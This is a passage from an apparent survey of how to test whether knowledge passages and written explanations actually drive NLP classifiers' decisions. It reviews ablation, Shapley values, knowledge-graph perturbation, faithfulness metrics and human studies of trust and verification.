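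| Passages given | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Either one alone | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Removing either A or B alone lowers the probability from 0.82 to 0.80 and leaves the label unchanged. An auditor who removes one passage at a time would conclude that neither matters, though removing both lowers the probability by 0.52 and changes the label. A and B are each sufficient, but only the pair is necessary. C and D are each necessary, but only the pair is sufficient. Removing either one lowers the probability by the full 0.52, so the two single effects add up to 1.04, twice what the passages contribute together.

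A common remedy is the Shapley value, which averages what each passage contributes across every possible order of adding the passages. A contributes 0.50 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second, for an average of 0.26. C contributes nothing if it comes first and 0.52 if it comes second, which also averages 0.26. The credit now adds up correctly, but the averages don't show that A would have been enough by itself and C would not. A developer can report the whole table for two passages, but a table for twelve would have to cover 4,096 combinations.

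The model's parametric knowledge can also serve as B. Editing the prompt doesn't remove that knowledge, so removing A would again change little.

### Estimating how far an answer depends on each piece

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Dependency Estimation for Reliable Question Answering*, trained a program called Knot to predict these effects without running every combination. The task was question answering on five datasets. Each question came with about eleven pieces of knowledge, including Wikipedia passages, sentences from a source text, and subquestions that a language model had written. To collect training data, they removed groups of pieces and measured what happened to the answer:

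effect = 0.4 × loss of correctness + 0.6 × change of answer

Knot estimates how far each piece covers 30 hidden factors, then combines the estimates for the removed pieces. For two pieces with coverage a₁ and a₂ of one factor, the formula is

joint coverage = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Two pieces that each cover 0.8 of a factor together cover 0.96, where simple addition would give 1.6. The predictions for a sample of 500 questions compare as follows with the measured effects of removing groups:

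| Method | Correlation with measured effect | Model calls per question, 12 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one piece at a time | 0.236 | 13 |
| Shapley values, 16 sampled orders | 0.570 | 193 |
| Knot | 0.731 | 0 |

The first row confirms that single removals are a poor guide when pieces overlap or depend on each other. But Knot's formula doesn't fit the case of A and B well either. In that case, the first removal has almost no effect and the second has a large one, whereas the formula gives the first removal the larger share. A later calibration step can partly compensate by making the curve steeper.

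The experiment also used a model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, that relied unusually heavily on its prompt. With all the knowledge removed from the prompt, it got 0.8% of the MMLU exam questions right, while guessing among four options would give 25%. Tong and colleagues counted a refusal as wrong, so the model must usually have refused to answer. A classifier that has to return a label would fall back on what it learned in training, and would probably appear to depend much less on the passages.

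The estimates can help find mistakes. Tong and colleagues took Knot's two top-ranked pieces for each answer, tested them by actually removing them, and gave the answer a risk score based on how fragile it was. Among the 10% of answers with the highest risk scores, 70% were wrong, 3.3 times the overall rate.

### Graphs that kept their accuracy and lost their meaning

*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested models that answer multiple-choice questions with help from the knowledge graph ConceptNet. A BERT encoder turns the question and a candidate answer into one vector, a second network turns related triples from the graph into another, and a final layer uses both to score the answer. The second network puts attention weights on paths through the graph, and developers had offered the path with the highest weight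 as the explanation.

They trained two such models, RN and MHGRN, on the real graph, froze them, and then altered every triple in one of five ways. Three methods changed only the relations, by swapping them at random, substituting the least plausible one, or letting a program learn which implausible substitutes kept performance high. The other two reconnected the triples to different concepts or deleted all but ten of them. The table gives accuracy in percent on two datasets, CommonsenseQA (CSQA) and OpenBookQA (OBQA).

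| Graph | CSQA, RN | CSQA, MHGRN | OBQA, RN | OBQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain BERT) | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Original | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped | 53.4 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Least plausible relations | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Reconnected | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| All but ten triples deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Learned substitutes | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
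| Graph vector set to zero | 53.1 | 54.0 | 64.8 | 66.4 |

To show how much the graphs had changed, they used three measures of similarity. One is the average plausibility of the altered triples, according to a model trained to judge which triples belong in the original graph. The learned substitutes lowered it from 0.94 to about 0.32 on CSQA and from 0.93 to about 0.25 on OBQA. The other two compare structure. One uses how tightly each concept's neighbours connect to each other, the other how many connections each concept has. Both convert the distance d between the two graphs into a score:

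similarity = 1 − d / (d + 1) = 1 / (1 + d)

The learned substitutes scored about 0.09 for clustering and below 0.002 for connections. These low scores overstate the change, because d adds up differences over every concept and so tends to be large in a big graph. The score for connections is also puzzling. Its formula, as printed, averages over the types of relation, and swapping the relations of two triples leaves every concept with as many connections as before. Unless swaps created many duplicates, the score should have stayed at 1, but it fell to 0.006. The plausibility score is easier to trust, but it covers only the triples that remain, and it was still 0.93 after all but ten were deleted.

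Raman and colleagues conclude from both datasets that such models don't use the graph as people would. On OBQA, the trained models' accuracy barely depended on the graph, since they did as well with ten triples as with all of it. Even with the graph's vector set to zero, RN kept 2.8 points of its 4.8-point gain over plain BERT, and MHGRN kept 4.4 of its 6.0. Much of the gain must have come from training with the graph or from some other difference in training, so a path through the graph is a doubtful explanation for a typical answer. However, the study doesn't report how often individual answers changed, so some may have become right while others became wrong, leaving accuracy about the same.

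On CSQA, all four simple alterations eliminated the gain, so the graph's content mattered. The learned substitutes preserved about half of it. The program that chose them received a reward for better answers, so it may have found relations that steer the model toward correct answers but make no sense to people. That would be a failure of the directional test, because the model would be responding to the graph but not to its meaning.

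The study also covered recommendation systems. One of them, KGCN, is a clear case of priming, because it needed a graph but did almost as well with random connections as with real ones. On music data, its AUC (the chance, in percent, that it ranks an item the user chose above one the user didn't) was 55.99 with the real graph, 55.91 with random neighbours for every item, and 50.96 with nearly all connections deleted.

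To evaluate the explanations, three people rated the top path for each answer option on 30 correctly answered questions per condition. They scored the paths from 0 to 1 on whether they made sense and whether they were relevant to the question and answer.

| Graph | CSQA, makes sense | CSQA, relevant | OBQA, makes sense | OBQA, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.360 | 0.081 | 0.357 | 0.111 |
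| Learned substitutes | 0.353 | 0.115 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

In one path from the original graph, "print" was an antonym of "handwritten", which suits a question about a man who wants his cards to be more personal. In the altered graph, the relation between the two words was "does not desire". Raters gave even the original paths very low marks for relevance, perhaps partly because they also saw paths for the wrong answers, which have little to be relevant to. The raters agreed only slightly, so small differences in the table are not meaningful. The faithfulness and plausibility of these explanations were therefore both doubtful.

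### Citations in money-laundering alerts

Banks' monitoring systems produce many alerts, and an investigator has to dismiss, monitor or escalate each one and document why. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) had a language model make this decision from policy texts, customer data, transactions and similar past cases. Each piece of evidence had an identifier, and the model had to cite identifiers for its claims. A program rejected any answer that got amounts and dates wrong or cited evidence the model hadn't been given.

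The full system adds counterfactual checks. The language model lists the facts behind its decision and proposes small changes to them that should reverse it, such as removing one suspicious transfer. A separate validator, either a set of rules or a small scoring model, tests whether the change alters the risk. The language model then runs again on the changed alert, and the system checks that its reasons and citations have changed to match.

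| Measure | Model alone | With retrieval | With retrieval and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited evidence exists | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Cited evidence contains the stated facts | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Valid reversing change found | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Faithfulness under evidence removal | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| F1 on alerts to escalate | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The middle column contains the most useful result. With plain retrieval, 96% of the citations pointed to real evidence, but the system passed the removal test only 57% of the time. Torres and colleagues call citations that play no part in the decision "decorative", and a bank that checked only whether the cited evidence exists would miss them.

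The improvement from the checks is harder to judge. The third row, which the paper calls "CF-Flip Rate", is the share of alerts for which the system could find a small change that reversed the validator's verdict or clearly moved its risk score. This is different from what "flip rate" has meant so far. A system with a component that searches for such changes should find more of them, regardless of what the language model bases its decisions on.

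In the removal test, the experimenters delete an important cited piece and run the model again. The model should stop citing that piece and adjust its "rationale/decision" in the expected direction. The program that rejects missing identifiers already enforces the first requirement, and a model might meet the second by rewriting its reasons while keeping its decision. Keeping the decision is also correct if another piece contains the same information. Separate figures for changed decisions and changed wording would have shown how much of the 0.76 reflects necessity. The alerts are synthetic, and the paper doesn't name the language models or give margins of error.

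### Explanations attached to worked examples

Prompts often include a few solved examples, and developers can attach an explanation to each. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations written by people, by the tested model, and by two other models, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. Each prompt had six examples, and the people and models writing the explanations knew the right answers to the examples but not to the test item. These explanations are about the examples, whereas a knowledge passage is about the test item. Both can be tested by removing or replacing them. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of four models from 2024 or earlier (GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3).

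| Task | Examples only | Own explanations | Human | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense (ECQA) | 79.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| Entailment (e-SNLI) | 72.4 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
| Sarcasm (SNARKS) | 58.7 | 55.6 | | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| Boolean expressions | 67.1 | 87.7 | | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Causal judgement | 61.9 | 65.0 | | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 72.4 | 69.0 | | 76.8 | 76.5 |

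The large gains were on sarcasm and Boolean expressions. On the two tasks with human explanations, no source improved on the examples alone by even one point.

Compared with a selection of explanations matched to their examples, swapping explanations between examples of the same task lowered accuracy by 4 to 10 points on average, depending on their source. Using explanations from a different task lowered it by 7.5 points. The content of the explanations therefore mattered, but an explanation written for another example of the same task could lower accuracy as much as one from a different task. On e-SNLI, swapping the explanations by o3-mini and GPT-4o mini lowered accuracy by 12.8 and 16.2 points respectively, more than the 11.3 points lost with explanations from another task.

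Dhaini and colleagues also tested whether more faithful explanations make better prompts. They scored the models' own explanations with two published measures and built prompts from the best-scoring or worst-scoring ones. Over all six tasks, the best raised accuracy by about one point compared with randomly chosen explanations, and the worst lowered it by about four, mostly because of mathematics. On the other five tasks, the explanations that one measure rated least faithful raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points, and those it rated most faithful raised it by 1.1. An explanation's usefulness in a prompt is evidently a poor sign of its faithfulness.

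That measure works by editing an explanation to support another label and giving it to the model as context in a new session. If the model switches to that label, the explanation counts as faithful. The test is directional, but a model that adopts the stance of whatever it reads, as several did in the stance-detection experiments, would get a perfect score. The test shows that the text can change the model's decision, which is weaker than showing that it did so the first time.

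The two measures gave conflicting results for about half of the explanations, which Dhaini and colleagues take as a warning against relying on either one. Part of the disagreement comes from the cut-off, since they counted only the top quarter of explanations as faithful under one measure. If half of the explanations count as faithful under the other, two unrelated measures would also disagree half the time.

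### The inserted-word test

When a model writes its own explanation, experimenters can add a reason for its decision to the input and check whether the explanation mentions it. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) insert a word into the input and look for cases where the prediction changes. In one example, a man in a black suit is playing an instrument, and the model must decide whether "a tall person in a suit" follows. It answers "neutral". With "a tall person in a blue suit", it correctly answers "contradiction", but explains that "a man is not a tall person". The explanation counts as unfaithful because it doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the answer.

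Atanasova and colleagues ran this test on T5, a small model by current standards, fine-tuned in four ways to predict and explain. When an inserted word changed the prediction, the explanation omitted the word in 41% to 60% of cases on e-SNLI, 75% to 88% on commonsense questions (CoS-E), and 67% to 84% on choosing the sentence that violates common sense (ComVE). A manual check of 800 explanations found no paraphrases of the inserted words, so simple word matching was enough to detect mentions of them. The inserted word might have changed the prediction indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to another part of the sentence. They think this is rare but did not test it.

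Their second method tests sufficiency by rebuilding the input from the stated reasons alone and checking whether the model makes the same prediction. One model labelled a pair neutral, with the explanation "just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it predicted that the second sentence follows from the first. On e-SNLI they could rebuild about 40% to 45% of the inputs, and the prediction changed in roughly a fifth of those.

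*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) describes a loophole in the inserted-word test. A model that copies its whole input into the explanation never omits the inserted word, so it gets a perfect score. A website that prints the retrieved passage in full would also get a perfect score, because any word an experimenter inserts into the passage will appear on the page, whether or not it affected the decision.

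The test also looks only at the final label. A word that moves a probability from 49% to 51% counts, and one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not. Siegel and colleagues therefore measure how far the whole set of probabilities shifts, from P before the insertion to Q after it:

shift = ½ × sum over all labels of |P(label) − Q(label)|

They then calculate the correlation between the shift and whether the explanation mentions the word. A model scores well only if it mentions influential words more often than harmless ones. For the largest Llama 2 model, explaining after it had answered, the results were:

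| Dataset | Word omitted after a changed label | Correlation of shift and mention |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA looks best on the original test and worst on the corrected one because its explanations repeat much of the question and mention most inserted words, regardless of how much those words influenced the decision.

The same loophole makes a more recent improvement harder to interpret. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025), four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters revised their explanations three times. In the best version, which gave the model the five input words that received the most attention during its prediction, the share of explanations that omitted a decisive word fell from 54.8% to 36.0%. But the explanations grew longer with each round, and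 longer ones scored better. Length can't account for all of the improvement, because free-form self-criticism produced the longest explanations but a smaller drop, to 47.6%. The correlation test would show whether the revised explanations also leave out words that don't matter, but the study reports only the original test.

### Testing the tests

All these methods infer the model's reasons from its behaviour because its true reasoning process is usually unknown, as *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) notes. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tried to get around this with a framework called Causal Diagnosticity, in which they created models whose reasons are known.

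They edit a model in two ways so that both versions give the same answer for different reasons. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both answer no, one because it now has her down as a researcher and the other as a lawyer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful for one version and unfaithful for the other. A good measure should give the matching explanation the higher score:

diagnosticity = share of pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher

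One study tested seven measures on two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and multi-step reasoning. Guessing would score 0.5. The most reliable measure, which rewords the model's reasoning and checks that the answer stays the same, scored between 0.51 and 0.61 and was significantly better than guessing in five of the eight combinations of model and task. A necessity test, which replaces the reasoning with dots, scored 0.82 for Qwen on checking facts but 0.28 for Gemma. No measure was significantly better than guessing on multi-step reasoning.

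The inserted-word test scored 0.000 throughout because both explanations in a pair got the same verdict, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. The test gives a yes-or-no verdict, and the main experiments used explanations written in advance, which wouldn't contain a randomly inserted word. Ties also affected the dots test, which scored 0.008 on facts with yes-or-no verdicts and 0.82 with graded ones. The zero therefore shows that the inserted-word test can't rank two given explanations, not that it always rated the wrong explanation higher. Atanasova and colleagues did not design it to rank explanations.

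The reasons treated as known are also uncertain. The edited model should find faithful explanations easier to predict than unfaithful ones, but on the analogy task this was true less than half the time, so those edits probably failed. In the main experiments, "editing" a model meant stating the new fact in its prompt. That fact is a knowledge passage, and the benchmark assumes that it produced the answer, which a test of passages has to find out. Faithful explanations were easy to predict on fact-checking, but this only weakly supports the assumption, because a model predicts text more easily when its prompt contains something similar. Zaman and Srivastava also repeated three tasks with a method that changes the model's weights. The measures ranked similarly, and on fact-checking the graded measures all scored close to 0.5.

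A passage's effect on a decision is easier to test than a written explanation, because the passage is in the input before the model decides. A developer can remove, replace or edit it and observe the effect. Siegel and colleagues distinguish explanations that reflect how a model decides from reasoning on which the prediction causally depends. For the second kind, the text must at least exist before the prediction, which is true of a retrieved passage but not of a reason written afterwards.

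### A reason that justifies without having caused

A serious argument for caring less about what caused a label is that a reader may need only one valid justification for it. A label can have several, as Siegel and colleagues point out about the human-written explanations in their datasets. This is often true of legal grounds. A lawyer may suspect a clause on instinct and find the ground later, which doesn't make the ground weaker. Ruggeri and colleagues made a similar argument for the reasons in their legal memory, although high attention to a reason doesn't show that it affected the label.

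A justification is enough when the reader can check it without the classifier and the classifier doesn't make the final decision. This is true for a customer who takes the termination clause to a consumer agency, because the agency will read the contract and the directive. It is largely true for an investigator who verifies the cited transfers and then decides whether to escalate an alert.

A stated reason that did not produce the decision misleads people who use it to predict the classifier or change its decision. If a website flags a contract clause for allowing termination without notice, the company may add thirty days' notice. But if the word "hereby" triggered the warning, the warning stays. A bank customer who disproves the stated ground for an alert may find the account still blocked because the alert was based on the customer's country. An auditor who reads only the stated grounds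 would never discover that. For these people, a correct justification can be worse than none because it leads them to try to fix or check the wrong thing.

A large enough collection of rules may also contain grounds for either label. When Gemma and Qwen gave different labels for whether a Bluesky post was rude, accurate quotations from the policy could support either one. Developers can guard against this by having the system also find the best ground for the opposite label. If that ground is equally strong, the original one doesn't show which label is correct, whatever caused the decision.

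The wording beside the warning should match the evidence. "This clause may be unfair because it allows termination without notice" is a legal claim that the reader can check against the contract. A developer should print "The classifier flagged this clause because it allows termination without notice" only after removing and editing the passage and seeing the decision change, since that wording makes a causal claim.

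## How people judge explanations built on added knowledge

A customer who is warned about a contract clause sees a label and some text, and has to decide whether to believe them. They usually can't check the effect of the legal reason by deleting it and running the classifier again. An explanation can seem better to these readers without helping them decide, and one that does help may not show how the classifier works.

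### Higher scores without clearly better ratings

Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, tested whether added knowledge improves the explanations that a classifier writes for its own labels. They used e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one pair, the first sentence describes a dog jumping for a Frisbee in the snow, and the second describes an animal playing with a plastic toy in cold weather. A good explanation has to link dog to animal, Frisbee to plastic toy and snow to cold.

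Their base model read the sentences with BERT and produced a label and an explanation. They compared it with models that had more knowledge:

- COMET completed commonsense triples about parts of each sentence, and the model received the average of the resulting vectors.
- Word vectors built partly from ConceptNet directed the model's attention to related words in the two sentences.
- GPT-2, fine-tuned on the task, wrote the label and then the explanation from its parametric knowledge.
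- In a "filtered ensemble", several models voted on the label, but only if their own explanation led a second GPT-2 to the same label. GPT-2 then wrote the final explanation.

They also included WT5-11B, a much larger language model from earlier work.

| Model | Accuracy | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 89.20% | 19.71 | −0.820 |
| COMET | 88.97% | 18.84 | −0.822 |
| ConceptNet | 89.02% | 20.1 | −0.799 |
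| COMET and ConceptNet | 89.07% | 19.66 | −0.809 |
| GPT-2 | 89.70% | 26.90 | −0.577 |
| Filtered ensemble | 90.24% | 27.09 | −0.577 |
| WT5-11B | 92.3% | 29.01 | −0.511 |

BLEU and BLEURT score an explanation by comparing it with one written by a person, and higher scores are better. Schuff and colleagues conclude that external knowledge can improve both labels and explanations. But nearly all of the improvement comes from the language models, which differ from the base model in much more than knowledge. COMET lowered all three scores, and ConceptNet hardly changed them.

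Results were more mixed on a separate set of stress tests. ConceptNet raised accuracy on numerical reasoning from 32.2% to 40.3%, while GPT-2 lowered it to 28.8%. GPT-2 also lowered accuracy from 52.0% to 42.8% when the sentences contained distracting negations.

### What BLEU and BLEURT measure

BLEU comes from machine translation and counts shared wording. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the shares of a text's single words, pairs, triples and four-word runs that also occur in the reference. If the text has c words and the reference has r, then

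BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where B is 1 for a text at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) for a shorter one.

In one contradictory pair, a man plays the accordion while happy people pass by, and a man performs a mime act while angry people glare at him. The human explanation mentions both contrasts in 23 words. The COMET model wrote "the man is either playing the accordion or a mime". Its four shares are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 4/7, and B is 0.27, so its BLEU is about 19. GPT-2 wrote "Happy people are not angry people." This has no three-word run in common with the reference, so its BLEU is 0, although it names a real contradiction too. (Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, which avoids such zeros but still rewards shared wording.)

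BLEURT is a BERT model trained to predict how people would rate a text against a reference. It can recognise a paraphrase that BLEU would miss. But neither measure uses the original two sentences, so a sound reason that the reference doesn't mention can still score badly. Neither uses any information about how the classifier chose its label.

### What the crowdworkers thought

For the human ratings, Schuff and colleagues chose 100 sentence pairs, half of which needed a lot of outside knowledge. They recruited 290 crowdworkers and discarded the 31% of responses that took less than five minutes. The workers judged seven models and the human-written answers on whether the label was correct and whether the explanation was correct, was grammatical, and included the necessary commonsense. They planned to collect 500 ratings per model on each of these four questions.

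Only two of the 112 pairwise comparisons among eight sources on four questions showed a significant difference. In both, the filtered ensemble's explanations were rated more correct than those of the other model, which was the base model in one comparison and the model with COMET and ConceptNet in the other. WT5-11B had the best automatic scores, but its ratings were not significantly better than any other model's.

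The paper's description of an "alarming disconnect" between scores and ratings is too strong for the labels. The models' accuracies differed by at most 3.3 points, or about three of the 100 pairs, and a difference that small could easily go undetected with 500 ratings per model. The two significant differences also favoured the model with the higher BLEU and BLEURT, so the ratings were consistent with the scores there. A more serious problem is that the human-written answers used as references ranked in the lower half on all four questions, because similarity to the references is a poor measure of quality if people don't prefer them.

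Workers did not find significantly more commonsense in explanations from the COMET and ConceptNet models than in those from the base model. These models also scored hardly any higher on automatic metrics, so there was little gain for the ratings to confirm.

### Convincing explanations of a system that did not exist

The crowdworkers rated explanations but made no decisions themselves. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) gave people decisions to make, along with "bogus explanations", their term for explanations unrelated to how the system works. Eighty participants each judged ten songs that had finished first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest between 1980 and 1998.

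In the first step, participants guessed each song's result from its title, singer, country, lyrics and a 20-second clip. In the second, they saw an AI's predictions and could change their answers. Half the participants also saw an explanation of each prediction.

A program, not an AI, chose the predictions so that half were right and somewhat under half contradicted the participant's first answer. For the explanations, the researchers picked a random line of the lyrics and had ChatGPT write a reason why that line had influenced the prediction most.

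| | Predictions only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 8% | 8% |
| – and the AI was right | 11% | 11% |
| – and the AI was wrong | 9% | 7% |
| People who switched at least once | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Median trust, from −2 to 2 | −0.55 | −0.22 |

People who saw explanations reported more trust but followed the AI no more often, and they were more sceptical that it could predict the next winner. None of these differences was statistically significant. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, and people in each group changed their answers only about 15 times in total, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. Giving an answer first may also have made people reluctant to change it.

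Of the 23 people who commented on the explanations, only two called them implausible. Nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, which the AI supposedly had no access to. When asked what the AI based its answers on, 12 people named the content of the lyrics. They had formed a reasonable but false idea of the system from what they had been told. Spillner and colleagues did not show faithful explanations to a comparison group, so we don't know whether people would have noticed the difference.

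### Passages with and without the AI's verdict

People can check a label against a retrieved passage. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison of retrieved passages with explanations written from them. Eighty people, 16 in each of five groups, checked claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. They were right 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and 74% with an explanation and verdict that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs. Reading the explanation took one minute per claim, while reading the paragraphs took two and a half. People shown both were no more accurate than people shown only the paragraphs.

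In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used a stronger system that searched the web to check sentences written by Gemini. The system was right on 87.7% of them, compared with 75.1% for unaided people. The researchers therefore concentrated on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident and only 60.5% accurate. Nine groups of people saw different parts of the system's output, and a tenth group saw none.

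| Study | What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| | Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| | Explanation and verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Jain and colleagues | Sentence only | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| | Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| | The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly below 61.5% |

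In both studies, showing people passages helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's verdict and justification helped more than passages alone when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people did worse than they did with no help. In the Google DeepMind study, search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy on these sentences.

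This benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer helped, and showing the full output with a confidence score lowered accuracy. Passages may therefore be most useful to people who are new to a task, such as consumers reading a contract.

### Legal provisions and moderation

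A legal ground is harder to check than a fact, because several provisions may seem to fit. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), 450 people reported illegal posts and chose the provision of German criminal law that each post violated. A third had AI help that suggested one provision with a rationale, a third had AI help that gave arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no help. Everyone with AI help received correct help on one illegal post and a planted error on another.

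When the AI was right, people chose the correct provision 86.7% of the time with a single suggestion and 82.0% with arguments on both sides, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, they chose correctly 46.0% of the time with a single suggestion and 74.0% with arguments on both sides. If these rates hold elsewhere, people will choose correctly more often overall with arguments on both sides when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. Arguments on both sides also took longer to use, with a median of 236 seconds compared with 204 for a single suggestion when the AI was right.

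The accuracy tests compare only the two AI groups, so they can't show whether either kind of help was better than none. Participants also had to explain their reports, and trained raters found no reliable difference in the quality of these explanations between the three groups, so people can evidently choose a better legal ground without arguing for it any better. According to the abstract, a single suggestion can make the explanations worse, but the results don't support this.

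Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) found in *Explainability and Hate Speech* that structured explanations made professional moderators 7.4% faster. Generic explanations made no difference, and moderators often ignored them.

### Whether people open the evidence

People can check a passage only if they read it. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), *Show me the evidence*, 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong, with two evidence documents per claim that opened on the same screen. They could use the verdict or choose to do more research. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

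People used 73.4% of the AI's right verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones. Explaining the verdict, or the AI's uncertainty about it, did not significantly change these figures. But people who saw such explanations opened fewer documents, so the explanations partly replaced reading the evidence.

Warren and colleagues plausibly credit the evidence with helping people assess the AI, but every group had the evidence, so the study cannot isolate its effect. Participants also declined more than a quarter of the correct verdicts, so declining a verdict does not necessarily mean they had caught an error.

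Across all participants, those who trusted the AI more followed it more often (a correlation of 0.43), but the paper reports a negative correlation within each of the three groups. These results can't both be right, because the groups hardly differed in trust or in how often they followed the AI.

People checked sources far less often in Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, where 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. They hovered over a citation, which revealed its web address, for only 9.8% of the answers that had any. The task probably explains much of the difference, because Warren and colleagues' participants had to decide whether to use a verdict and had the documents in front of them.

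Answers with citations received higher trust ratings than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random links, taken from other people's questions, were trusted less than relevant ones. According to the abstract, even random citations raised trust, but when people had checked the random links, average trust was 7.55, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations.

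The website found even the relevant citations by searching Google for text that ChatGPT had already written, so they had no part in producing the answers. Readers could still use them to check an answer, but would have been wrong to take them for ChatGPT's sources.

### Two classifiers behind the same screen

Suppose two classifiers, S and T, give the same labels and display the same legal reasons for every clause in a study, but only S uses the reason to reach its label. Participants would trust both equally, follow both equally often and catch the same errors, so researchers couldn't use these outcomes to distinguish S from T, however many people took part.

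Such studies can still show whether a passage is worth displaying. If people catch more wrong labels with the passage than without it, the passage helps them, whether or not the classifier used it. An experiment should measure how people judge right and wrong labels separately, and include a group that doesn't see the passage. A trust questionnaire can't replace that comparison, because higher trust is an improvement only if it is warranted.

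To measure how well people understand the classifier, an experimenter could run a separate test that asks participants to predict the label of an edited clause before the classifier is run on it. If the edit removes the problem named in the displayed reason, most people would expect the warning to disappear, which might be correct for S but wrong for T.
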